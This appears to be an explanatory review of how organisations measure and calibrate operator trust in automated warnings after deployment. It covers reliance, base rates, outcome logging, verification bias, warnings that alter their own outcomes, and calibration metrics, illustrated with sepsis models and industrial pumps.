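# Calibrating Operator Trust in Automated Decision Support After Deployment

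## Trust, reliance and warning accuracy

Automated decision support is any system that examines a case and gives a person a warning, a diagnosis or a recommendation, but leaves the decision to that person. For example, hospital software flags patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sensors on a factory pump set off an alert before a bearing fails. An AI assistant suggests a change to a program. The operator is the person who receives the output and decides what to do, such as a nurse, pilot, technician or programmer.

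Once an automated decision support system is in daily use, operators may follow it too readily or ignore it too often. Separately, its output may be wrong more often than it indicates. Calibrating operator trust after deployment means using evidence from daily work to find and correct both problems.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the result is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting in line with a system's output.

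Operators' trust in an aid often doesn't match their reliance on it. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, points out that someone may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a record of what operators did.

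Reliance takes two forms, a distinction that goes back to Meyer (2004), *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. Acting against ice when the warning comes on is compliance, and doing nothing about ice because the warning is off is reliance on silence. (Meyer calls the second simply "reliance", a word that most other authors use for both.) A false alarm (a warning when no danger is present) gives the pilot a reason to comply less, while a miss (a danger that draws no warning) gives the pilot a reason to rely less on silence. Reliance on silence is also much harder to study, because the pilot takes no action that researchers can observe.

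Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called roughly the same pair "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

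Both definitions depend on whether the system was right in the case at hand. How often operators agree with a system is therefore a poor guide to either, as Raees and Papangelis argue. Someone who accepts every output of an accurate system will do well on average but will also accept all of its errors.

Two tendencies, automation bias and alarm fatigue, lead to these errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong warning, or to overlook a problem because no warning came. *Alarm fatigue* is the weakening of operators' responses when alerts are frequent and mostly false. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, trace it to low alarm thresholds, which designers choose in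 order to miss as few dangers as possible. Slight deviations then trigger alarms, most of the alarms prove false, and operators respond later and less often.

These labels are easy to apply too quickly. If a nurse dismisses an alert after examining the patient, and the patient turns out to be well, the nurse handled that case correctly. A high rate of dismissed alerts could mean either alarm fatigue or a bad alert.

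### A calibrated warning and calibrated trust

A warning is calibrated when its stated or implied probability matches how often it proves right. This definition does not involve the operator. If it rains on 80% of the days for which a model gives an 80% chance of rain, the model is calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 70% of the days for which the model gives a 90% chance, the model is overconfident.

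Trust is calibrated when the operator's expectation matches the system's actual reliability, both in general and in the kind of case at hand. Lee and See use *specificity* for trust that attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. For example, a nurse may trust a monitor's heart-rate alarms but doubt its oxygen alarms whenever the finger probe has slipped. This specific trust is probably more useful than any overall rating of the monitor.

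Either of these two properties can fail while the other holds, but people often confuse them. Correcting the numbers on the screen may not correct operators' trust, and sensible behaviour by operators doesn't prove that the numbers are sound.

Participants in Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned to discount an AI's overconfident scores when they received feedback. The study showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. In one condition the scores were much too high. The AI was right half the time, and the best policy was to believe it only when its score was above 75%. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether the AI had been correct. Their share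 of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, although the scores remained just as overconfident. In another condition, where high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt.

Wiczorek and Meyer's own experiment shows the opposite failure. Eighty students sorted products into intact and faulty, first alone and then with an aid that showed a red or green cue. For half of them, the cues were right 90% of the time, which was better than the students managed unaided. They still used the aid too little and trusted it only about as much as they trusted themselves. The other half had an aid that was right 70% of the time, worse than their own judgement, and they relied on it too much. Feedback after each decision helped with the better aid but did not cure the over-reliance on the worse one. The mismatch came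 from the students, since each aid's accuracy stayed the same throughout.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether better-calibrated forecasts of rain and loan repayment would be enough to correct people's trust in them. For rain, recalibration cut the average gap between stated and actual probability from about 9 percentage points to under 1. Participants' reported trust did not change, though the experiment leaves open whether it was right to begin with. People tend to read high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, and decisions moved closer to the forecasts only when Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated figures to offset this. Operators may therefore misjudge a probability even when the displayed figure is accurate.

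*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which an AI that was right 70% of the time helped people name the city in a photograph. One group saw confidence scores that averaged 80%, and another saw scores that averaged 60%. Only 26% of the first group noticed the overconfidence, and 29% of the second noticed the underconfidence. People with the overconfident AI accepted more of its wrong advice, and their accuracy rose by 7 percentage points with its help, compared with 12 for people who saw well-calibrated scores. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. About three quarters now noticed it, but they also came to distrust the AI's answers themselves and rejected correct advice.

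Feedback is the most likely reason people adapted in the dots experiment but not in the first photograph experiment. Li and Steyvers gave feedback after every round, while Li, Yang and colleagues gave none until their second experiment. The error was also smaller, at ten points. At work, operators may not find out whether a warning was right until days later, if at all, so it would be rash to count on experience to correct a misleading signal.

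### What a change in the base rate does

In a hypothetical example, a system checks 10,000 cases in a month, 200 of which have a fault. It gives 500 warnings, of which 150 are correct and 350 are false alarms. It misses the other 50 faults.

The *positive predictive value*, the share of warnings that are right, is 150 out of 500, or 30%. An operator wants to know this when a warning appears. The *sensitivity*, the share of real faults that draw a warning, is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and matters to anyone concerned about missed faults.

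If the same detector is installed at a site where faults are half as common, the *base rate*, the share of all cases that have a fault, falls from 2% to 1%. The detector still catches 75% of faults, which is now 75 out of 100. It also still gives false alarms on about 3.6% of sound cases, the same rate as at the old site (350 out of 9,800). The new site has 9,900 sound cases, so it gets about 354 false alarms.

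| Per 10,000 cases (invented) | Base rate 2% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a fault | 200 | 100 |
| Right warnings | 150 | 75 |
| False alarms | 350 | 354 |
| Misses | 50 | 25 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | about 17% |

In general, with sensitivity *s*, base rate *b* and false-alarm rate *f* (the fraction of sound cases that draw a warning):

positive predictive value = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

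When *b* is small, almost all cases are sound, so even a low *f* produces many false alarms. To get back to 30% at the new site, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate by about half without losing sensitivity.

An operator who moves to the new site after learning at the old one that nearly one warning in three is real will expect warnings to be real almost twice as often as they are. A "30% likely" label that was accurate at the old site is overconfident at the new one, even though the detector has not changed. The absence of a warning, however, is slightly more reliable at the new site, where 25 of about 9,571 silent cases hid a fault, compared with 50 of 9,500 at the old site. A single measure of trust in "the system" would hide these opposite changes.

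Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have low predictive value because dangerous conditions are rare, and that operators then often respond slowly or not at all. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) noted that car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms precede one. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to designers who ignore the base rate when they balance false alarms against misses.

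The share of warnings that are correct can fall sharply when the condition is rare. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025) calculates this share for a model that detects sepsis. When half the patients have sepsis, 91% of positive results are correct. The figure falls to 63% when 15% of patients have sepsis, 35% when 5% do, and under 17% in a low-risk clinic where 2% do. About a third of the study's own sample had sepsis, a far higher proportion than an ordinary emergency department would see.

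Real sites differ in more than the base rate. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed one widely used sepsis model through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The predictive value, meaning the share of flagged patients who later developed sepsis, ranged from 13% at the University of Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the least sepsis, in 1.8% of the encounters analysed, and a predictive value of 20%. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, but the predictive value was lower there because the model wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

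The developer, Epic Systems, had also tested the model and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients with the condition above patients without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The scores at the four outside sites were 0.82 to 0.92, so the developer's results held up well by that measure. But nurses could not have used those results to predict what share of flagged patients would develop sepsis, which was about one in eight in Michigan and one in four in Oregon.

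Even at a single site, the predictive value depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) examined the same model elsewhere and found a predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per prediction. The lower figure means about 24 false alerts for each true one, which is the ratio nurses would face if they saw every alert.

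A test before release can thus show that a detector is worth installing, but people have to learn at each site how far to trust its warnings.

### What users, developers and maintenance staff can see

Users, developers and maintenance staff each have a different part of the evidence. Users see what the patient looked like, what the machine was doing and what else was going on. Developers see the logic of the system and the totals across many cases and sites. Maintenance staff see the physical or technical cause, such as a worn part, a corroded connector or, in software, a data feed that has stopped.

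Suppose one of the 350 false alarms in the invented example was a vibration warning on a pump. The operator found the pump running quietly and noticed a lorry unloading next to it. The developer could see that the reading had crossed the threshold and that this site produced more vibration warnings than any other, but the log didn't record lorries. A maintenance technician removed the sensor and found a loose bracket that let it pick up movement from the floor. A developer with only the totals might well raise the threshold, which would make the system miss real bearing faults, and the technician could fix this bracket without ever learning that forty other pumps have the same one.

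Evidence of misses is even more scattered. A missed fault produces no warning, so developers cannot count it from the log. An operator discovers it when the machine breaks down, or a technician finds the damage after opening the machine for some other reason.

The organisation therefore starts by keeping a shared record of warnings, responses and outcomes. It can use this record to measure first how accurate the warnings are, then how much operators rely on them. User reports and maintenance findings help explain the results. The organisation then decides which warnings to repair, adjust or retire, tells operators what to expect from them, and measures again.

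## Recording warnings, responses and outcomes

A usable record follows one case from the moment the system examines it until someone finds out whether there was a fault. In the invented example, the record of the false vibration warning could show that software version 2.3 gave pump 14 a score of 0.41 at 09:12 on 3 March, against a threshold of 0.35. It could also show that the warning appeared as a yellow banner on the control-room screen, and that the day-shift operator opened it at 09:20, having thought beforehand that the pump was running normally. The operator's response could be recorded as no action, with a lorry unloading next to the pump given as the reason. The final entry could be the outcome check on 10 March, which found that the bearing was in good condition and the sensor bracket was loose.

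If any of these entries is missing, some question about the warning or the operator has no answer.

| Entry | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Which outcome belongs to which warning? Did the warning come early enough to help? |
| Software version | Did accuracy change because of an update? |
| Score and threshold | Do the scores match how often faults occur? Would a lower threshold have caught this miss? |
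| What the screen showed | Did the operator reject a clear warning or overlook an obscure one? |
| Who saw it, and when | Did the warning reach anyone before the decision? |
| Operator's judgement beforehand | Did the warning change the decision? |
| Intended action and reason | Did the operator disagree with the warning, and on what grounds? |
| Action taken | Did anyone carry out the operator's decision? |
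| Outcome check | Was the warning, or the silence, right? |

Cases without a warning also need a record, though a shorter one, with at least the case, time, version and score. Otherwise nobody can check a sample of the 9,500 such cases in the invented example.

### Between the warning and the action

Hospital records usually include the treatment and the result, but often omit what happened between the recommendation and the treatment. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this gap into steps. The clinician has to consider the recommendation and form an intention, and someone has to carry out that intention.

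A log that contains only the software's recommendation and the patient's treatment does not show why the two differ. If the software recommends antibiotics and the patient receives none, the clinician may never have seen the recommendation, which points to a problem with the display. The clinician may have seen it and disagreed, which could be under-reliance or good judgement. Or the clinician may have ordered the drug and the patient refused it, in which case the clinician's trust in the software does not explain the difference. Logging that the recommendation appeared on screen still does not show whether anyone considered it.

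Agreement is just as ambiguous, because a clinician who gives the recommended drug may have been about to give it anyway. It therefore helps to know what the operator thought before seeing the recommendation. Asking every time would slow the work and might change how people decide, so it is probably better to ask in a random sample of cases. Sometimes the operator has already recorded this judgement, for example when a doctor enters a provisional diagnosis before the warning appears.

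Yang and colleagues give a simplified model of how far the final action can mislead. Every decision is yes or no. Clinicians intend to follow a share *a* of recommendations, and staff carry out a share *e* of all intentions and do the opposite in the rest. The treatment then matches the recommendation in this share of cases:

*a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *e*)

If *a* is 90% and *e* is 80%, the result is 74%. A manager who concluded from this that clinicians follow 74% of recommendations would blame them for lapses that mostly happened afterwards.

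Monthly totals also cannot replace individual records. In another invented example from the same paper, treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in half the patients and does nothing for the others. Clinicians who follow 90% of recommendations for the patients who benefit and 50% for the others follow 70% overall. Clinicians with the opposite pattern also follow 70%, but the rate of bad outcomes among their patients is 4 percentage points higher.

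Existing standards cover only part of the record. *CDS Hooks*, from the health-data standards organisation HL7, specifies how a hospital's records software exchanges information with decision-support services. When a clinician accepts or overrides a recommendation, the software can send the supplier the recommendation's identifier, the response, the time, and optionally a reason and a comment. If the clinician ignores the recommendation, the software sends nothing, partly because the clinician may still act on it later. A supplier who depends on this feedback will therefore miss much of the evidence of alarm fatigue.

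The standard also has an "outcome" field, but it contains only "accepted" or "overridden", not what happened to the patient. A draft of the next version, HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, keeps the same fields and has no standard place for the clinician's earlier judgement or the patient's later condition, although hospitals and suppliers could add them as extensions.

In the European Union, the AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime, from December 2027 for some categories and August 2028 for others. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, one purpose of the logs is monitoring after release, but the law prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and software versions are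 not enough for high-risk work, because many failures arise from how people and AI divide tasks and check each other. An organisation that wants to study reliance will probably have to record more than the law requires.

### Establishing the outcome

How to check an outcome depends on the kind of fault. A technician can open a pump and inspect the bearing. A laboratory can test a blood sample, although tests can also miss cases or raise false alarms. Later events, such as a breakdown or a return to hospital, are easy to record but arrive late and may have other causes. When no test is conclusive, as is often the case with sepsis, experts have to review the case.

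The reviewers should not know whether the system gave a warning. A reviewing doctor who has seen "sepsis likely" may read an ambiguous fever as sepsis, and the warning is then counted as correct because it influenced the doctor. Removing the warning from the file may not be enough, since a sudden order for antibiotics can reveal it. It helps to hide the staff's response as well, when the reviewer doesn't need it, and to include cases that had no warning.

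Blind review cannot remove the influence a prediction has already had on the outcome. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. An emergency department may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the algorithm has rated as high risk, in which case the prediction helps cause the readmission that confirms it.

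Reviewers will also disagree. Two people can judge each case separately, with a third judging the cases they dispute, and the record should include all the verdicts. Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell", because forcing a verdict on every case would hide uncertainty. Suppose reviewers confirm 130 of the 500 warnings in the invented example, reject 330 and cannot settle 40. The positive predictive value then lies between 26% and 34%, depending on how many of the unsettled warnings were right.

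Staff can confirm a warning about a bearing as soon as the bearing fails, but they cannot call the warning false until the bearing has run through the whole follow-up period. If they count only settled cases, they will overestimate the warnings' accuracy, and if they count every open case as a false alarm, they will underestimate it. The organisation can avoid both errors by fixing a follow-up period in advance, say 30 days, and counting only warnings at least that old.

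Some outcomes take too long or cost too much to measure. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe substitutes such as readmission within 30 days in place of 90, or billing codes in place of a diagnosis. These substitutes can be inaccurate and get worse over time, so someone has to compare them with the real outcome occasionally.

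*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) explains that developers with no outcome data can compare the system's current output with its earlier output, such as its average confidence or how often it makes each kind of prediction. But this only shows that the output has changed. In the invented example, halving the base rate cut the number of warnings from 500 to 429. A developer would notice the drop but could not tell from the count that a smaller share of the warnings were right.

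### Checking cases that drew no warning

Organisations tend to check the cases that drew a warning, because someone is already looking at them. Statisticians have called the resulting error *verification bias* since at least the 1980s. For example, a doctor is more likely to order a biopsy after a positive test than after a negative one, so cancers that the test missed tend to go uncounted.

A system appears better when the organisation looks less for misses, because undiscovered misses are left out of the sensitivity calculation. Suppose breakdowns reveal only 10 of the 50 misses in the invented example. Dividing the 150 right warnings by the 160 known faults gives a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 75%.

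Checking a random sample of the silent cases corrects this error. If reviewers examine 950 of the 9,500 and find 5 faults, they can estimate that all the silent cases contain 50, which brings the estimated sensitivity back to the correct 75%.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only five faults. If samples of this size contained 1.6 faults on average, only 2.5% of them would contain five or more. If they contained 11.7 on average, only 2.5% would contain five or fewer. Multiplying these averages by ten gives a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 117 misses, or a sensitivity of 56% to 90%. Four months of the same sampling, with 20 faults in 3,800 cases, would narrow this to about 66% to 83% if the detector and the faults stayed much the same.

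Reviewers' mistakes can distort these estimates more than chance does. Suppose reviewers catch every real fault but also report a fault in 1% of sound cases. Among the 945 sound cases in the sample, they would report nine or ten nonexistent faults in addition to the five real ones. The estimate would rise to about 145 misses, and the sensitivity would fall to 51%. A second, independent review of every reported fault would remove nearly all of this error and involve only about 15 cases.

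In *RAISE*, a proposal for AI safety in radiology, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) suggest that experts check a certain percentage of a system's outputs. The sample has to include scans on which the system found nothing. Reviewers can also take more cases from just below the warning threshold, where misses are often more common, if they weight each case to correct for its greater chance of selection. A sample drawn only from that range would leave out faults to which the system gave very low scores, and operators have no hint of those.

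### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some warnings concern a fault that is already present, such as a cracked bearing. The technician who replaces the bearing can see the crack, which confirms the warning. Others concern something that has not happened yet, and a successful response prevents the event that would have confirmed them.

If operators had prevented 100 of the 150 breakdowns correctly predicted in the invented example, only 50 of the 500 warnings would have been followed by a breakdown. The warnings' apparent predictive value would fall from 30% to 10%. Their apparent sensitivity would fall from 75% to 50%, because the 50 breakdowns that had no warning would still happen. The organisation might then retire the warning as inaccurate, even though the figures fell because operators had used it to prevent breakdowns. If operators began to ignore the warning, more pumps would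 break down and it would appear to have become more accurate.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the same bias in the readmission example. Clinicians may arrange follow-up appointments for patients the algorithm rates as high risk, and some of those patients then stay well, so the observed predictive value of a high-risk rating is too low. In the researchers' simulations, monitoring that ignored this effect was the fastest method to detect the decline when the algorithm got worse for all patients, partly because the apparent predictive value had already dropped when the algorithm came into use. In other situations, it could be among the slowest.

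One remedy is to estimate what would have happened without the intervention, using high-risk patients who did not receive it. If one in five went untreated, an analyst can count each of them five times so that they represent the whole group. This works only if the record includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It also requires some untreated patients at every level of risk, and there are fewer of these patients as clinicians follow the algorithm more closely.

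Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid the weights. They compare predicted with actual risk among untreated patients only, using a control chart, which raises an alarm when errors accumulate beyond a limit. They show that this can work under either of two assumptions:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of any other recorded factors in the analysis, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated.
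- Doctors may act on information that is missing from the record, but the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time.

Under the second assumption, the method can detect a change in the predictions' accuracy but can't measure their initial accuracy. The assumption fails if, for instance, doctors begin to distrust the algorithm and give more weight to their own examination. When the researchers simulated such a shift at the same moment as a real deterioration in the algorithm, the method's power to detect the deterioration fell by 30%. They considered this coincidence unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the algorithm got worse.

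Over-reliance can also delay detection of a deteriorating algorithm. The researchers simulated doctors who ignored the predictions, others who treated patients in proportion to predicted risk, and others who treated almost everyone above 50% risk and almost no one below. When the algorithm deteriorated mainly for the highest-risk patients, the alarm came much later with greater trust, because nearly all of those patients were treated and dropped out of the data. When the change also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

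Feng, Gossmann and colleagues then tested the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and started monitoring in December. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Changes in anti-nausea medication, in the mix of patients or in their general health could explain it. This is reasonable evidence that the method can detect a change in real data, although the researchers had set the chance of a false alarm at 20%. It provides little evidence about how the method handles warnings that alter their own outcomes, because the doctors who treated these patients never saw the model's predictions.

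*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of systems that influence what they predict, notes that a related form of monitoring requires the model's causal effect to be identifiable from the data. If clinicians treat every flagged patient, past records contain no untreated flagged patients for comparison, so the organisation has to create a comparison itself.

### Silent periods and withheld warnings

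In a silent trial, the system examines real cases and stores its warnings without showing them to operators, and the organisation later compares the warnings with the outcomes. Running the trial before launch takes nothing away from anyone, although it delays any benefit. The results reflect ordinary care, in which operators prevent some events without the system's help. They also go out of date as the equipment, the patients or the software change.

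A silent trial raises an ethical problem if someone reads the stored warnings while there is still time to act. For example, a researcher who sees that a patient may be dying can't just keep collecting data. The organisation should decide beforehand who can see the warnings and when, and which warnings would justify alerting the operators.

*Just Trial Once* (2025) shows how data from a randomised trial can help evaluate later versions of a model. Some staff in the trial receive no alerts, and their patients' outcomes help set limits on the results to expect from a new version. The method assumes that when a model gives no alert, staff act as if there were no model. This assumption fails if staff check a patient less carefully because no alert has come. Researchers can test it by comparing patients for whom the trial's model would give no alert. These patients should fare equally well whether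 or not staff have the model.

Once a system is in use, the organisation can withhold a random share of its warnings. In the invented example, withholding 10% of the 500 warnings would leave 50 cases with no warning to prompt a repair. About 15 of these should end in a breakdown, recovering the true predictive value of 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. Of the 450 warnings that operators saw, about 45, or 10%, would be followed by a breakdown. The difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of showing the warning, which the organisation could not calculate from the log alone.

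Withholding warnings at random leads to about ten breakdowns a month that a warning would have prevented. That may be acceptable for a spare pump but not for a fire alarm or a patient in danger. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues mention withholding recommendations at random only "when it is deemed ethical". It is easier to justify when there is real doubt about whether the warning helps, when the harm is small or reversible, and when another safeguard would catch a serious fault. An organisation could also restrict the experiment to scores just above the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about the strongest warnings. Operators need to know that the absence of a warning is a less reliable sign of safety during the experiment, even though knowing this may change how they behave.

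Randomising the treatment instead of the warning answers a slightly different question, and it does not always help. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated randomised treatment with odds that favoured the recommended option. Randomisation sped up detection when the algorithm got worse at predicting outcomes for patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the problem concerned patients without one, because fewer patients went without an appointment than when clinicians decided freely.

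### What a statistical test can add

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor AI with formal statistical tests. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. They say existing checks are often manual and sporadic, so patients may come to harm before clinicians notice a decline in performance.

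Under this proposal, the hospital chooses a measure of performance, records its value before release, and sets the largest drop and the false alarm rate it will accept. After release, it collects new outcomes and tests whether performance has dropped by more than the limit. This is clearly better than waiting for complaints, because the hospital commits to a standard before anyone has seen the results.

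Such a test controls for chance, but not for a misleading outcome. Dolin and colleagues leave the analysis of causes to future work. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the apparent fall from 30% to 10% in the invented example would count as a statistically significant deterioration, even though it came entirely from operators preventing breakdowns. Before setting the limit, the organisation has to specify whether "right" means that the pump broke down or that it would have broken down without the repair.

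## Measuring how accurate the warnings are

Once outcomes are recorded, the organisation can measure how accurate the warnings are. In the invented example, the positive predictive value is 30%, the sensitivity is 75%, and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of sound cases that trigger a warning) is 3.6%.

The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the share of warnings that are false, which is 350 out of 500, or 70%. A supplier could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate under 4% even though operators find that 70% of the warnings are wrong. The false-alarm rate helps a manager estimate how often the system will interrupt people over machines that have no fault. It is less useful to an operator facing a warning. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that such measures start from the outcome,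 which nobody knows yet when the prediction appears.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases the system gets right, is even less useful when faults are rare. It is 96% in the example, but a system that never gave a warning would score 98%.

### A reliability table

If warnings include a probability, the organisation can also check whether the probabilities are accurate. Suppose each of the 500 warnings in the invented example has a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%. A *reliability table* groups the warnings by probability and compares each probability with the share of warnings in that group that proved right.

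| Stated probability | Warnings | Expected to be right | Actually right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 45 | 15% | 11–19% |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 60 | 40% | 33–48% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 45 | 90% | 79–96% |
| All | 500 | 175 | 150 | 30% | 26–34% |

The *observed-to-expected ratio* shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low on average. Here it is 150/175, or 0.86. A ratio below 1 means the warnings overstate the risk.

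But the ratio doesn't show that the 20% and 50% warnings overstate the risk while the 80% warnings understate it. An operator who heard only that "the system exaggerates" might discount every warning, including the strongest ones, which are right nine times out of ten. The understatement could be due to chance, though, because the stated figure of 80% lies just inside its interval. The evidence for the overstatement is better, since 20% and 50% lie outside theirs.

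A *reliability diagram* shows the same comparison as a graph, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of warnings that proved right on the vertical axis. The system overstated the risk at points below the diagonal and understated it at points above. When a system can state any probability from 0 to 100%, someone has to group the probabilities into bands, usually five or ten of equal size, or draw a smooth curve. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues note that the choice of bands affects how the diagram looks.

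They also give a real example, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, the model ranked malignant tumours above benign ones very well, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted (an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23). Nearly the whole calibration curve lay above the diagonal.

### Intercept, slope and summary scores

The calibration intercept and slope describe the error with a line instead of a table. Both use log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is −1.39 for a probability of 20%, 0 for 50% and +1.39 for 80%. The analyst fits this equation to the outcomes by logistic regression:

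log odds of being right = *a* + *b* × log odds of the stated probability

To find the *calibration intercept*, the analyst fixes *b* at 1 and estimates *a*. Like the observed-to-expected ratio, the intercept shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. The ideal is 0, and a negative value means they are too high. In the invented example the intercept is about −0.28, so correcting the probabilities means multiplying the stated odds by 0.76, which would turn a stated 50% into 43%. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates the intercept and slope together, which would give −0.18 in this example, so anyone comparing two intercepts should first check how each was estimated.

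The *calibration slope* is the value of *b* when the analyst estimates both. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, or spread too widely. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model that might predict a risk of nearly 100% in a group where 75% of patients have the outcome, and nearly 0% in a group where 25% do. A slope above 1 means that the probabilities are too cautious, or spread too narrowly. The slope in the example is 1.2, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.96 to 1.45, so the true slope could be 1.

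A straight line can also miss part of the error. Here it would change the three stated probabilities to 14%, 46% and 82%, leaving the middle one still six points too high. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that parts of the curve can lie far from the diagonal even when the intercept and slope are good.

Their paper includes a model for blocked coronary arteries with errors of both kinds. Its developers used data from patients at 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease. When other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, Austria, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, which by itself would have made the predictions too low, so something other than the base rate must also have been different.

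The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probability and the share right, weighted by the number of warnings in each band. In the example it is:

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07

The stated probability is therefore too high or too low by an average of seven percentage points. Some of this error is noise, because the share of correct warnings in each band varies by chance. With the same numbers of warnings, even a perfectly calibrated system would have an average error of about 2.5 percentage points.

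The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a right warning and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A right warning labelled 80% adds 0.04 to the total, and a false one adds 0.64. The total for the 500 warnings is 81.5, which gives a score of 0.163. Labelling every warning with the average, 30%, would score 0.21, so the separate probabilities give operators more information than the average alone.

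The calibration error and the Brier score are both worth calculating, because labelling every warning 30% would reduce the calibration error to zero but would not help an operator decide which warning to attend to first. Correcting the three labels to 15%, 40% and 90% would also remove the calibration error, but would lower the Brier score only from 0.163 to about 0.158. Most of the remaining score arises because the system cannot separate right from false warnings within each band, and new labels cannot fix that.

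Many published studies report neither figure, only the ranking measure mentioned earlier, the *area under the curve*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the fault scores higher than one without it. Dividing every probability by 100 would make the warnings badly inaccurate but leave the area unchanged.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give an example of how much calibration can matter. In data on two million UK patients, two models of heart disease risk ranked patients almost equally well, with an area under the curve of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham model overstated the risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham model would select 206, nearly twice as many.

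### Warnings that state no probability

Many warnings consist of a light, a colour or a phrase such as "sepsis likely", which only implies a probability. The organisation can still measure how often each type of warning is right and compare the result with what operators expect. If there are several levels, it can check that red warnings are right more often than amber ones. It can also measure the risk when no warning appears, which is about 0.5% in the invented example, and compare that with what operators expect.

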